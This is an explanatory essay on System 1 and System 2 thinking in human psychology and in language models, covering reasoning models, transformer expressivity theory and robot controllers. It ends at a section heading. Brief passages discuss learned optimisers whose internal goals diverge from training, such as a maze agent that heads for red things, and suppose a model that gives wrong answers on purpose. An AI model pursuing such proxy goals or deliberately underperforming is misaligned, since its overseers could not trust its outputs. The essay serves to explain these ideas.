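# System 1 and System 2 in machine intelligence, and the objection that two systems fragment one model's objective

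## Fast and slow thinking in people and in language models

System 1 and System 2 are the popular names for two kinds of human thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. AI researchers have borrowed the names for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because some of these models answer at once and others write out their reasoning at length first. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likens ordinary language models to System 1 and those that reason before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to System 2.

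A single model can now give both fast and slow answers. Some people see two systems in such a model, others see one system that gets more or less computation, and others think two systems can develop from a single objective. A practical objection is that if developers train the fast answers toward one objective and the slow answers toward another, the same model may act by different standards depending on how long it reasons. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "system" and "objective" mean, and people use both words in several senses.

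### Two kinds of thinking in psychology

The standard demonstration is a short arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

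Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, put this problem into a three-question test and gave it to 3,428 people, most of them university students. A third of them got every question wrong and 17% got all three right. Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes first even to people who end up with the right one. People working on paper had often crossed out 10 cents beside a final answer of 5 cents, and never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. And people did much better on a similar problem about a banana and a bagel, whose numbers made them more likely to calculate. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* describes a 2023 follow-up with 59 studies and more than 73,000 participants, in which people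 were again strongly drawn to 10 cents.

Frederick credits the names System 1 and System 2 to a 2000 article by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, though Stanovich had already used them in 1999. Daniel Kahneman made them famous with his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from its first chapter, describes System 1 as operating quickly, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control, and System 2 as giving attention to mental work that demands it. The answer to 2 + 2 comes to mind automatically, but to work out 17 × 24, most people have to follow a procedure they learned at school while holding the partial results in mind. Their pupils widen as they do it, and it would be unsafe to try while turning left into heavy traffic.

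In *Two Systems in the Mind*, the text of a prize lecture, Kahneman (2012) apologised for the terms "System 1" and "System 2" and called the systems "fictitious characters" with no distinctive home in the brain. He defended the terms by saying that people find it easier to think about agents than about abstract types of process.

Other psychologists, including Stanovich, had meanwhile stopped using the names. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) object that "System 1" and "System 2" suggest exactly two systems in the brain, which is more than most theorists want to claim. "System 1" in particular lumps together many unrelated things, from emotional reactions to skills that have become automatic with practice. Evans and Stanovich instead refer to Type 1 and Type 2 processing, two kinds of process that any number of systems might carry out.

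Evans and Stanovich also narrowed the definition. Earlier accounts gave each type of process a long list of attributes, such as fast, parallel, unconscious and prone to bias for Type 1, and slow, serial, conscious and correct for Type 2. These attributes often don't occur together, and Evans and Stanovich treat most of them as correlates rather than defining features. They define a Type 1 process as autonomous. It runs when its trigger appears and makes little demand on working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. Type 2 processing does need working memory, and it supports hypothetical thinking, which requires keeping what one supposes separate from what one believes. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an essay on these definitions, gives the example of someone who imagines knocking an apple out of a tree with a stone without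 coming to believe that the real apple has moved.

This definition does not include speed or accuracy. A chess master's instant move is usually strong, and someone who reasons carefully from a bad rule will reach a bad answer. Some psychologists doubt that even this minimal division is needed and hold that one kind of process can explain the data.

### How a language model answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and it produces a probability for each token that might come next. A sampling procedure uses these probabilities to pick a token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A reply of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred forward passes.

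In the usual design, every pass through a language model uses the same stack of layers, whether the next token is trivial or the answer to a hard calculation. A model that has to give the product of 17 and 24 immediately must therefore fit the whole calculation into very little processing. It can avoid this limit with a chain of thought, which is intermediate text written before the answer. For example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the two add up to 408. Once 340 and 68 are in the text, later passes can use them, and only a simple addition remains. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same as for an instant answer, but the model makes more passes.

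An ordinary language model will often write a chain of thought if the user asks for one. A reasoning model has been specially trained to write one, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the bat-and-ball problem, each with its own reasoning and final answer. The program gives 1 to every attempt that ends in 5 cents and 0 to the rest. If three succeed, the average score is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it. In a simple version of the method, training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failures less probable, in proportion to these margins.

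The checking program in this example does not evaluate the reasoning. Training reinforces right answers along with whatever tends to precede them, which over many problems can include habits such as checking a result or starting again. Li and colleagues note that words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" accompany this sort of checking in the output of o1 and o3. They also describe a variant in which a separate model, called a process reward model, scores each reasoning step as feedback.

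A hybrid model uses one set of weights for both styles. In thinking mode it reasons at length before it answers, and in non-thinking mode it answers directly. A marker in the input text can be enough to switch modes, because training has tied it to one style. Some models also let the user set a thinking budget, which limits how much they reason and is usually measured in tokens. When the model reaches the limit, it has to answer with whatever it has worked out by then.

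It is debatable how well the psychologists' terms fit language models. Li and colleagues match models to systems by speed and step-by-step analysis, which Evans and Stanovich consider typical of the two types but not defining. Their definition rests on working memory and hypothetical thinking. A chain of thought holds intermediate results, somewhat like working memory, and it can follow up a supposition ("say the ball costs 10 cents") and then drop it. But a model that answers at once also has the whole question available at every pass, so it is unclear what it would mean for such a model to do without working memory. Calling the two modes "Type 1" and "Type 2" is therefore a hypothesis about them, whereas "fast" and "slow" are safe descriptions.

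### Three meanings of "objective"

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. A single hybrid model answering the bat-and-ball problem can illustrate the paper's three notions of an objective.

The training objective is the loss or reward that training adjusts the weights to improve. (Hubinger and colleagues call it the base objective.) When a model learns to predict text, the loss at each position is

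−log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a training text continues with "5" and the model had given "5" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, using natural logarithms. Raise the probability to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. In reinforcement learning the training objective is the expected reward, which for the eight attempts above comes down to the chance that an attempt ends in 5 cents. A reasoning model has typically been through both kinds of training. Either way the number belongs to the training process. After training ends, the model's answer depends on its weights and its input, and the loss or reward plays no further part in it.

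The internal objective is the quantity that the system itself optimises while it answers. Hubinger and colleagues call this the mesa-objective, and they say a system has one only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some criterion represented inside it. Our model might do this in thinking mode. It tries 10 cents, gets a total of $1.20, tries 5 cents, gets $1.10, and stops. It is reducing the gap between the computed total and the stated one. In non-thinking mode, the same model might produce "5" only because texts about this famous puzzle continue that way. It would then have no internal objective, because it would not be searching.

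We cannot tell from good results alone whether a network is carrying out a search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but does not optimise anything; its designer did the optimising. They also warn against picturing an internal optimiser as a little agent inside the network, since a network that carries out a search is itself the optimiser.

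The behavioural objective is the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. Hubinger and colleagues define it formally as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, meaning a flawless method for working back from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. A single answer of 5 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle reveals very little about this objective, because it fits two goals equally well: giving the correct price, and giving the answer that usually goes with bats and balls. Changing the question can separate them. If the bat costs exactly $1.00 and the pair still costs $1.10, the ball costs 10 cents, and a model that answers 5 cents has apparently been matching the famous puzzle. Training on the original puzzle alone would have rewarded both goals equally. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with an agent that learns to reach the doors of a maze in which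 every door is red. When the doors are blue and other objects are red, the agent may turn out to have learned to head for red things.

Researchers have begun to use language models to infer a model's objectives from its behaviour. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) includes a prompt for listing the objectives a model appears to be optimising, based on its responses from successive stages of training. Each objective must show a clear trend and make sense to an ordinary reader. The resulting objectives describe the model's behaviour and may or may not correspond to something inside it.

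A behavioural objective is easy to find. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a brick has one, if "do whatever this brick does" counts. Ascribing a goal to a model, or a different goal to each of its modes, is informative only when the goal is simpler than a list of the model's answers and predicts how the model will answer new questions.

### Two behaviours, two mechanisms, two objectives

"Two systems" is just as ambiguous. The claim that a model contains two systems may mean only that it shows two behaviours, with quick and slow answers that differ in, say, length or the mistakes they contain. It may also mean that two mechanisms produce those answers, using different kinds of computation and not just different amounts. Or it may mean that the fast and slow answers serve two objectives. People can easily infer each claim from the one before it, but neither inference is valid.

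One mechanism can produce different behaviours. Frederick's example of a problem with no intuitive answer is the square root of 19,163. An old method for finding such roots is to guess, divide the number by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat with the average as the new guess. Starting from 100, one round gives 145.8 and three rounds give 138.43, which is correct to two decimal places. More rounds take longer but give a more accurate answer. An observer who saw only the two outputs might well suspect two methods, although the same method produced both. Evans and Stanovich make a similar point about people. Type 2 reasoning can itself be slow and careful, quick and casual, or anything in between, so a difference in pace or care does not establish a difference in type. Likewise, a hybrid model that misses the bat-and-ball problem in one mode and solves it in the other has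 shown two behaviours, but finding out whether it has two mechanisms takes further evidence, some of it from inside the network.

Having two mechanisms also doesn't mean having two objectives. Most adults recall that 2 + 2 is 4 but have to work out that 17 × 24 is 408. Recall and long multiplication are very different mental processes, but people use both to get the right answer.

A single mechanism can even serve two objectives. A route planner can use the same search to find the fastest road to the airport or the one with the lowest tolls, changing only what it minimizes. The objection about conflicting objectives therefore doesn't depend on whether a hybrid model is one system or two. Its modes could conflict or agree in either case.

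Whether a model has two objectives also depends on what "objective" means. Suppose developers train a model's direct answers by text prediction and its reasoned answers by reward. The model has had two training objectives, which anyone with access to the training code can confirm. But this doesn't show whether either mode optimises anything internally, or whether the two modes have different goals. On the bat-and-ball problem, both kinds of training favour the answer 5 cents. Conversely, developers might give both modes the same reward for the same right answers, and the fast mode might learn to recognise the famous puzzle while the slow mode learns to solve the equation. The difference would show up only when someone changed the puzzle, for example by making the bat cost exactly a dollar, so that the right answer became 10 cents.

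## The case for two systems

People who see two systems in AI usually mean that slow thinking takes a different kind of computation from fast thinking, so making a fast system larger or training it better will not produce slow thinking. This claim entered deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, several years before reasoning models existed, and at first it was about what the networks of the time lacked.

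### The missing System 2

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, made the claim in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019), a keynote lecture at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. His slides label System 1 "Current DL" (deep learning) and System 2 "Future DL".

Bengio doubted that bigger datasets, bigger models and faster computers would close the gap. He observed in the lecture's abstract that deep learning had mostly worked on perception and other tasks that people do without conscious thought. He wanted networks that could also handle situations unlike their training data, as people do by recombining what they know. For example, someone trapped in a car can think of breaking the window with a headrest without ever having seen it done.

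He also proposed a mechanism in which a network would hold a large "unconscious" state. Attention, a procedure for selecting relevant information, would pick out a few elements of it at a time as a "conscious" state, or thought. Reasoning would be a sequence of these selections. Such small thoughts can be useful because a few variables are often enough for a good prediction. For example, a dropped ball will fall whatever else is happening in the room.

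*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) gives the fullest version of the argument. A driver on a familiar road home can chat with a passenger, but has to stop talking and think at a roadblock. Goyal and Bengio infer that the brain holds "two very different types of knowledge", one that people can put into words and reason about, and another that is intuitive. Knowledge can move between the two. For example, someone learning a language applies its grammar rules slowly and with effort at first, but after enough practice may speak fluently and forget the rules. Goyal and Bengio conclude that deep learning needs to change "in qualitative and not just quantitative ways".

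In Goyal and Bengio's account, System 2 depends on System 1 for most of its work. Even planning, a typical System 2 activity, needs System 1 to supply candidate plans, because there are far too many possible plans to examine one by one. Goyal and Bengio compare conscious processing to a top-level program, which suggests something like a short script that calls on a large library. They also don't suggest that the two systems have different goals. For example, the driver still has the goal of getting home after reaching the roadblock.

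By 2022 researchers were applying the distinction to language models. *ThinkSum* (Ozturkler, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls what a language model does in one pass per token "fast associative thinking" and carries out the slow part outside the model. One test question defines a "binne" as any furry four-legged creature and a "bam" as a simple dwelling, then asks who a binne bam is for. Direct prompting gives "people" a probability of 55% and "animals", the correct answer, 44%. ThinkSum has the model list five examples of each word, such as cat and mink for "binne" and hut and cabin for "bam". A program outside the model then combines them in all 25 ways ("a cat cottage is a place for"), collects the model's probabilities for each and averages them, which raises the probability of "animals" to 65%. On another task, picking the odd word out of a list, the method raised GPT-3's accuracy from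 27% to 80%, which was also the average human score.

The neural network and the program that does arithmetic on its outputs are two different mechanisms, but both are meant to answer the question correctly.

Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known statement of this view about language models in a talk for a general audience. A slide in Karpathy (2023), *Intro to LLMs*, reads "LLMs currently only have a System 1". In his chess example, System 1 proposes moves, which is enough for speed chess, while in a serious competition System 2 also keeps track of the tree of possible continuations. He wanted language models to "convert time to accuracy". A program that stores a tree of possibilities and decides which branch to explore next would be a new mechanism, but a single mechanism can also convert time to accuracy. For example, the repeated-averaging method for square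 roots gets more accurate as it runs for more rounds.

In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues liken reasoning models to System 2 and present them as the answer to this complaint. They trace System 2 in AI to three older technologies: programs that apply rules of logic, tree search of the kind that helped computers master Go, and reinforcement learning. They say reasoning models came from combining these with ordinary language models. A reasoning model can still be an ordinary language model with further training, writing one token after another, even though this history makes System 2 sound like an addition from outside. It need not run a logic program or store a search tree when it answers.

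In *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches*, Lee (2026) reports that Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, described the move from System 1's fast pattern recognition to System 2's deeper reasoning as AI's next milestone. Bengio had called for much the same move almost seven years earlier, but he expected it to require new architectures, with separate modules that a network could recombine as needed. Long written reasoning arrived first, and it was a new behaviour from much the same kind of network. This history is good evidence for two behaviours, but the claim of two mechanisms needs other evidence.

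### A fast solver, a slow solver and a controller

*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, an architecture that implements the two systems as separate fast and slow solvers. A "metacognitive" controller monitors and directs the system's own thinking.

Every new problem goes to a fast solver. It draws on past experience, takes the same time however large the problem is, and reports its answer with a level of confidence. The controller then makes a quick check. It accepts the fast answer if too little time or memory remains for anything more, or if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake. Otherwise it makes a more careful check, and calls a slow solver only if

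expected reward of slow answer − expected reward of fast answer > expected cost of running the slow solver.

Suppose the problem is to plan a delivery route, and the fast solver proposes a route worth 10 points with a confidence of 0.6. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues multiply the two numbers, which gives the fast answer an expected reward of 6. If the slow solver has averaged 9 on problems like this, running it should gain 3 points. The controller will run it if the penalty for doing so is 2 points, but not if it is 4.

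The slow solver isn't always better. As the system gains experience with a task, the fast solver may handle it well enough that the slow solver adds nothing, much as people learn to read without effort.

SOFAI is a clear case of two mechanisms with one objective. The controller can choose between the solvers only because it measures both answers, and the resources used in thinking, on a single scale. If the fast solver minimised distance and the slow one minimised tolls, the subtraction in the rule would be meaningless until someone set a conversion rate between miles and dollars.

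The 2021 paper describes the design without reporting results. In *Fast and Slow Planning*, Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023) tested a version on planning problems, including some with several agents where a plan must account for what each agent knows. It solved a wider set of problems than existing planners, with a trade-off between time and accuracy that the researchers considered acceptable. This supports combining the two systems as an engineering choice, but it doesn't show that a system without such a division would have to develop one.

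*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) presents a more recent version, which uses a language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. Earlier versions typically chose one solver for each problem, but this one is meant to have the two work together over several rounds. The controller still treats them as separate components. However, they are less clearly different kinds of mechanism than a store of past solutions and a planning algorithm, because they may be nearly identical networks with different training.

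### What a single pass cannot compute

The best argument for a difference in kind is mathematical, and it applies even when the fast and slow solvers are the same network. Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks in which every layer can pass information to each position in the text from other positions, usually only earlier ones. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights, depending on how many tokens it may write before it answers.

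Following a chain of pointers is a good example. Suppose a text has numbered lines that each point to an earlier line. Line 8 reads "go to 6", line 6 reads "go to 4", line 4 reads "go to 2" and line 2 reads "go to 1", so four steps from line 8 lead to line 1.

With a chain of thought, the model can write 6, 4, 2, 1. In each pass, it looks up one line and writes down the result. Following a thousand pointers takes a thousand tokens, but each pass is no harder than before.

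A model that must answer immediately has to do all the steps within its layers. It can use fewer layers by working on every line at once. After the first layer, each line's position holds the number of the line it names. In the second layer, line 8 copies the 4 held at line 6, which is two steps along the chain, while line 4 copies the 1 held at line 2. In the third layer, line 8 copies the 1 now held at line 4, and 1 is the answer. Three layers have followed four pointers, and each further layer doubles the distance, so L layers can follow 2^(L−1) pointers. But the number of layers is fixed when the model is built, so a long enough chain will exceed what they can follow.

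Complexity theory gives reason to doubt that any shortcut would let a transformer follow pointer chains of every length in one forward pass. Researchers model a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, whose depth is the longest path from input to output. Longer inputs make the circuit wider but no deeper, so one pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Following pointers is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If a transformer could do it in one pass for chains of every length, all problems solvable with that much memory would be in TC⁰, but complexity theorists generally conjecture that some of them are not.

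Merrill and Sabharwal work out how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the length of its chain of thought. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some harder ones at most up to the "context-sensitive" languages |
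| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. A transformer can imitate one by writing down the current state after each symbol. Merrill and Sabharwal extend this to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and show that a transformer can imitate t of its steps by writing t tokens. Writing only a logarithmic number of tokens may add almost nothing, since they know of no concrete problem for which it helps.

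The limits apply to transformers with a fixed number of layers and with numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. To conclude that particular problems are out of reach, Merrill and Sabharwal also need conjectures such as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The class NC¹ includes the simulation of finite-state machines. The positive results use an idealised form of attention that excludes the current token, and they slightly generalise the usual way of rescaling a network's internal values. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, supports the limit on single passes by placing essentially all known results without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

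The limits also concern what happens as inputs grow without end, so they don't imply that a given model will fail at a given length. A 32-layer transformer using the doubling method could in principle follow more than two billion pointers in one pass, provided it was wide enough to store the line numbers and had learned the method. If a real model fails after ten pointers, the reason may be its training rather than its architecture.

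*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in trained networks. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it. It proves that no transformer can exceed this ceiling if its chain of thought is replaced by something that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens. This holds regardless of training, because the theorem limits what the network can compute when it answers.

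In one task, He and colleagues had small transformers combine a series of reorderings of five objects, each reordering drawn from a set of 60, and give the overall result. Transformers that had learned to write the running result after each reordering solved series of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased this chain before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, about one in 60. Transformers trained to answer without a chain did well on short series but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers could handle longer series before failing. This pattern fits the theory, and it appeared at lengths that matter in practice.

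He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on two sets of math problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. These figures are harder to interpret because nobody knows the ceilings of these problem sets, and because a model that has learned to rely on a chain may do worse without it than a model trained to answer directly.

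The mathematics and the experiments together make a strong case that long written reasoning can do things that a single pass cannot. In that precise sense, the two differ in kind. But this difference is a poor way to separate System 1 from System 2. He and colleagues prove that any constant number of passes is still "shallow", so their theory groups a thinking mode limited to 1,000 tokens, whatever the size of the problem, with the instant answer. It also counts a model in non-thinking mode as doing long written reasoning if the model works through a long problem in its reply.

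Nor does the theory involve a second system. Merrill and Sabharwal define a chain of thought by applying one function f repeatedly:

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

Here x is the question, f is the transformer, and the dot means "append the next token". The function and its weights are the same at every step, so the theorems measure how much a single network gains from repetition and from reading what it has written. They don't involve objectives, so a transformer that had learned to give the wrong answer on purpose would need the same chain of thought to work out which answer was right.

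### Robots with two networks

Some robots have two networks. A model large enough to understand an instruction such as "put the spoon in the bin" is usually too slow to control an arm, so engineers pair it with a smaller, faster one.

Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, named the two halves of Helix, its 2025 robot controller, after the psychologists' System 1 and System 2. Helix's System 2 is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, with 7 billion parameters. It interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. System 1 has 80 million parameters and produces movements 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, also from 2025, is divided the same way, with System 2 running 10 times a second and System 1 running 120 times. About 1.3 billion of its 2.2 billion parameters are in the vision-language model. In Helix 02, a successor from early 2026,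 Figure added a "System 0" that runs about 1,000 times a second and handles balance and coordination, which makes three systems if each rate counts as a separate one.

Two separate networks can be trained on one objective. Figure trained both halves of the original Helix together on a single loss, which measured how far the robot's movements were from the recorded ones.

In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence studied what happens when the two halves have different losses. They started from the company's controller π0, which consists of a vision-language model, called the backbone, and a smaller "action expert" that takes the backbone's internal states as input and produces movements. This arrangement lets π0 update its commands 10 times a second, compared with about 1.3 times for controllers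 that output movements as tokens.

A neural network learns through gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the loss. In π0, the gradients from the action expert's loss also flow back into the backbone. But the action expert starts with random weights, and Driess and colleagues found that its gradients damaged what the backbone had already learned about language. When told to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of trash instead.

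Freezing the backbone would protect its knowledge, but a robot trained this way scored 0%. The backbone had never learned from robot data, and its internal states didn't contain enough information to guide an arm.

Driess and colleagues' solution, knowledge insulation, is to block the action expert's gradients from the backbone while teaching the backbone about movement in another way. They convert recorded movements into tokens and train the backbone to predict them, just as it would predict text. The action expert learns to produce the same movements as continuous numbers. Random noise is added to a recorded movement, and the expert learns to predict the change that separates the noise from the original. In simplified form the total loss is

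−Σ log p(next token) + α × (error in the predicted change)²,

where α sets the weight of the second term. Because of the block, the first term trains only the backbone and the second only the action expert. There is then no trade-off for α to settle, and Driess and colleagues simply set it to 1. When the robot is working, it uses the action expert for its movements, so it keeps the speed. They also trained the backbone on ordinary image-and-text data to help it retain its general knowledge.

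On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform about as well as the insulated model. The insulated model also followed instructions better, and the roughly 20% of extra computation it needed during training was small next to the time saved. But on DROID, a public set of robot tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each plus or minus 0.09, which is too close to show which is better. On a set of longer simulated tasks, the insulated model succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a rival method.

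When Driess and colleagues also trained the model on image-and-text data, it could follow instructions well even without the block, so the experiments don't prove that fast and slow objectives clash unless engineers keep them apart. The researchers attribute the damage largely to the action expert's random starting weights. Another design, which produced movements through the backbone's own weights and added far fewer new weights, also followed language better than π0, which is consistent with that explanation.

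Both losses also train the model to reproduce the movements in the recordings, one as tokens and the other as continuous numbers. The robot has two mechanisms and two training objectives, but the trainers intend a single behaviour. Driess and colleagues consider blocking the gradients sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict actions. The method also requires a boundary between two sets of weights at which to stop the gradients. A hybrid language model has no such boundary, because its fast and slow answers come from the same weights.

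## The case for one system

In Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems, slow reasoning is one function applied repeatedly to a growing text. Some people who study the human mind think deliberation works in much the same way. They think it consists of fast steps, with memory carrying results from one step to the next, and that it takes longer because each step has to wait for the one before.

### Fast steps and a memory

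Kaj Sotala argues for this view in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*. The argument starts from Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 2 processing as the kind that needs working memory. Sotala points out that working memory can't do anything alone. Other processes have to supply its contents and transform them, and Type 1 processes do most of both.

In Kahneman's example of 17 × 24, the first step might be 10 × 24 = 240, which to Sotala feels about as automatic as 2 + 2 = 4. The rest of the problem also breaks into easy pieces:

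| Automatic step | What working memory then holds |
|---|---|
| 10 × 24 = 240 | 240, with 7 × 24 still to do |
| 7 × 20 = 140 | 240 and 140, with 7 × 4 still to do |
| 240 + 140 = 380 | 380, with 7 × 4 still to do |
| 7 × 4 = 28 | 380 and 28 |
| 380 + 28 = 408 | 408 |

Many adults can do every step on the left without effort, but the right-hand column takes effort. Someone who forgets the 240 halfway through has to start again, even if they know their multiplication tables. People also have to keep the original problem separate from the piece they are working on, or they might report 240 as the answer.

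Sotala goes through the first ten activities that Kahneman lists for System 2, since arithmetic could be an unusually convenient example. Counting the letter "a" on a page takes automatic recognition of the letter and a running total. Walking faster than usual takes repeated automatic comparisons between actual and intended speed. These breakdowns rest on introspection, and Sotala is unsure about one of them, searching memory to identify a surprising sound. They show that deliberation could work this way, but confirming it would take experiments.

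Sotala doesn't reduce everything to Type 1, because the memory stores, and perhaps the rules that determine which automatic process to trigger next, remain special to Type 2. People have to learn these rules, and they can learn bad ones. For example, someone could learn to replace the answer 4 with 5 whenever they think of 2 + 2. Deliberation corrects a mistaken intuition only if the person knows a better procedure and recognises the situation, which is itself an automatic step.

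### The same idea in a language model

A language model fits this description even better than a person does. The same weights produce every token in its chain of thought by the same operation, and the written text serves as the memory. Sotala's account needs special rules for choosing what to do next, but in a language model an ordinary forward pass does this, without a separate controller like the one in SOFAI. For example, the pass that follows "10 × 24 = 240" makes "7 × 24" a likely continuation.

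The parallel is limited because human working memory holds only a few items and loses them quickly, whereas a chain of thought keeps thousands of tokens exactly as the model wrote them. A model can still copy a number wrongly or fail to pick out the right one, even though the number is still in the text.

Memory is also a weaker distinction between fast and slow thinking in a model, because a model in non-thinking mode reads its own earlier tokens too. Thinking mode uses the same memory for longer, and for work that isn't part of the reply.

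Besides the text, later passes can use the network's internal values at earlier positions, which may include intermediate work that the model never wrote down. However, a fresh copy of the model could rebuild these values by reading the same text, because they depend only on the weights and the text.

The more serious difficulty is that shared weights rule out a second network but not a second mechanism within the same network. A phone runs a chess program and a calculator on one processor, using the same basic operations, but they are still two programs. Similarly, a network's weights might contain one routine for recalling the answers to famous puzzles and another for working out answers, with the input determining which one is active.

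### What the critics of two systems have shown

In a similar debate in psychology, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) argue in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* that all judgments follow rules of the form "if these cues, then this judgment". One of their examples is an optical illusion in which perception is entirely automatic but still follows a rule. A dot with shading at the top looks hollow and a dot with shading at the bottom looks raised, because the visual system interprets shading as if light came from above. Turning the page upside down reverses the effect.

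Kruglanski and Gigerenzer add that one rule can serve both intuitive and deliberate judgment. People often unthinkingly favour a name they recognise, and they can also do so as a deliberate policy. Used deliberately, name recognition predicted the winners of 128 men's singles matches at Wimbledon at least as well as the official rankings.

Evans and Stanovich reply that even if intuition and deliberation both follow rules, distinct mechanisms may still carry them out. This is a good reply, and it applies equally to the claim that a language model must be one system because every token comes from the same weights. But it shows only that two mechanisms are possible.

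Evans and Stanovich draw their positive evidence from experiments in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is believable but doesn't follow, and 71% of people accepted it. When an argument of the same form had an unbelievable conclusion, 10% accepted it. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% for believable conclusions and 56% for unbelievable ones. On average, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability raised it by 47.

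When people have to hurry or hold something else in memory, they rely more on belief and less on logic. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these conditions merely made the task harder, people would guess, and both belief and logic would influence their answers less.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's theory can explain this result too. It predicts that people with little mental capacity to spare will use whichever rules are easiest to apply, and checking whether a conclusion sounds true is easier than checking whether it follows. Evans and Stanovich anticipate this explanation and cite brain imaging that shows different regions are active when people answer from belief than when they answer from logic. That is stronger evidence, but it doesn't rule out Sotala's account, because a chain of steps would also engage whatever regions hold the intermediate results. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on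 their article, argues that Evans and Stanovich's model, in which an automatic answer stands unless reflection intervenes, looks much like the single-process theory they reject.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh dispute the idea that the features of each type go together. Sotala summarises several counterexamples from their 2018 article *The Mythical Number Two*. A skilled typist types without conscious attention to the keys, but only after deciding to write something. The answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem occurs only to someone who intends to solve the problem, but people can't control it, since no experiment has found a way to make 8 or 13 cents come to mind first. So a single process can be both uncontrollable, a supposed feature of Type 1, and intentional, a supposed feature of Type 2.

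Evans and Stanovich had already accepted this in 2013. They think a single defining difference is enough to distinguish the two kinds of thinking, and call it a straw man to demand that all the features line up. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer had calculated that six two-way features give 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, of which a strict two-system theory would allow only two. Evans and Stanovich doubt that any theory in psychology could meet that standard.

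Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), replying to Evans, Stanovich and three of their colleagues in *The Insidious Number Two*, object that a defining feature unconnected to any other feature would predict nothing. They also quote passages in which their opponents still describe Type 1 processes as fast and effortless. The objection would defeat a theory that predicted no correlations between features, but Evans and Stanovich predict some and state when these should fail. For example, people with higher cognitive ability should do better on unfamiliar abstract problems, but this advantage should largely disappear when a realistic setting makes the right answer easy to see. Experiments have found this pattern. The rest of Melnikoff and Bargh's criticism still matters for AI, because knowing that a model answered quickly doesn't tell us whether its answer was biased.

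### Intuitions that are already right

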